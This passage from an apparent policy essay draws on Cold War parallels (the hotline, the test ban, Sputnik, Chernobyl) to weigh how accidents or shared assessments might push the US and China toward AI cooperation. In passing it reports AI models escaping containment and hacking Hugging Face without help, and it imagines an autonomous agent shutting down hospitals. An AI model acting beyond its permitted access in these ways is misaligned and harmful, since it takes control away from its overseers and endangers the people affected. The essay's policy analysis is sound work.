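During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the "hotline", a direct line between Washington and Moscow. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Khrushchev had offered three a year, and the Americans wanted at least seven. Both countries later exploded more bombs underground than they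 had tested before the treaty.

Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev suggested building weapons together. Kennedy did propose a joint expedition to the Moon in September 1963, but nothing came of it. Fear helped the two governments finish agreements they already understood, the hotline and the test ban. Diplomats had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, and the Americans had proposed better emergency communications six months before the missile crisis. No government has a draft treaty for a joint AI laboratory, so after a similar scare, leaders would probably choose limits or alerts. This is why MacAskill wants a detailed design ready in advance.

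Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, warn against such comparisons. They argue that AI differs from nuclear weapons as a technology and in how it affects security, and that Cold War thinking ignores every country except the two rivals. These differences mostly make agreement on AI look harder. Experts still dispute whether AI could escape control, whereas leaders in 1962 knew what a nuclear explosion would do.

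A different kind of shock made the Cold War race faster. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, Americans realised that a similar rocket could carry a warhead to their cities. Within a year the United States had founded NASA and a military research agency, now called DARPA, and increased funding for science teaching. It also resumed nuclear cooperation with Britain, so the shock brought allies closer even as it deepened the rivalry with the Soviet Union. In January 2025 the investor Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and many Americans wanted to race harder.

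An AI accident could make leaders more willing to accept joint control or more determined to compete. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that OpenAI had trouble containing its models, but also that those models could hack a well-known technology company without help. A Chinese general might reasonably decide that China needed models with the same ability.

The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 is a closer parallel to loss of control, because nobody intended an attack. The Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, until a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Five months later governments adopted a convention that obliges countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours, but they did not put their reactors under joint control. The US-Chinese incident channel is similar to the convention but weaker, since it obliges neither government to report anything.

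### What could move leaders further

Observers most often say that a worse accident could make leaders change course. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thinks major AI legislation or global cooperation is unlikely before serious incidents occur, and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University said much the same before the September summit. But for that to happen, both governments would have to agree that AI had acted on its own. If an agent running on American servers shut down Chinese hospitals, Beijing might well suspect an American cyberattack, and to prove otherwise, Washington would have to reveal how the agent worked.

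A government would learn more from an accident at home than from one in a rival's country, which it can blame on the rival's carelessness. A similar accident could soon happen in China. If Chinese models remain four to eight months behind, they will match GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker of the two models in the July accident, between about November 2026 and March 2027.

An assessment of the danger that both sides trusted could persuade leaders to change course without an accident. In the 1980s American and Soviet scientists each calculated that smoke from a nuclear war could cause a "nuclear winter". Gorbachev and Reagan then agreed to destroy some of their missiles, though each country kept its own arsenal. Gorbachev later said the scientists' findings had been a great stimulus to act.

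Scientists have begun to do something similar for AI. In April 2026 Yao, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua and Western researchers including Yoshua Bengio met in London and signed a joint statement. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026) reports their forecast that groups with limited skills could acquire some of the hacking abilities of a state within a year. The forecast has a date, so officials in both countries can check it. But it concerns people misusing AI, which is easier to predict than AI escaping control. The UN General Assembly also established a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Beijing would trust the panel more readily than Washington would, given the Trump administration's hostility to global governance.

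If China nearly caught up, Trump could no longer assume that the United States would win "by a lot", and Chinese executives could no longer regard the worst risks as an American problem. Both sides would then have more reason to see the danger as shared, but also more reason to hurry, because even a week's delay could put either one behind. Near-parity would probably lead to cooperation only if an accident or a trusted assessment had already convinced both governments that the danger was real.

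Public opposition to data centres could also change leaders' minds, though mostly in Washington. Superville and Tang report that data centres became an election issue in 2026, as Americans in both parties worried about farmland, water and electricity bills. Trump kept supporting the data centres while other politicians distanced themselves. A joint laboratory would need huge data centres too, so voters' anger is a better argument for slowing down than for pooling. China is under less pressure, at least over electricity, which Yang counts among its main advantages in AI. An American president who sought a slowdown for this reason would be asking for something China needed less, and Beijing could demand something in return, most likely chips.
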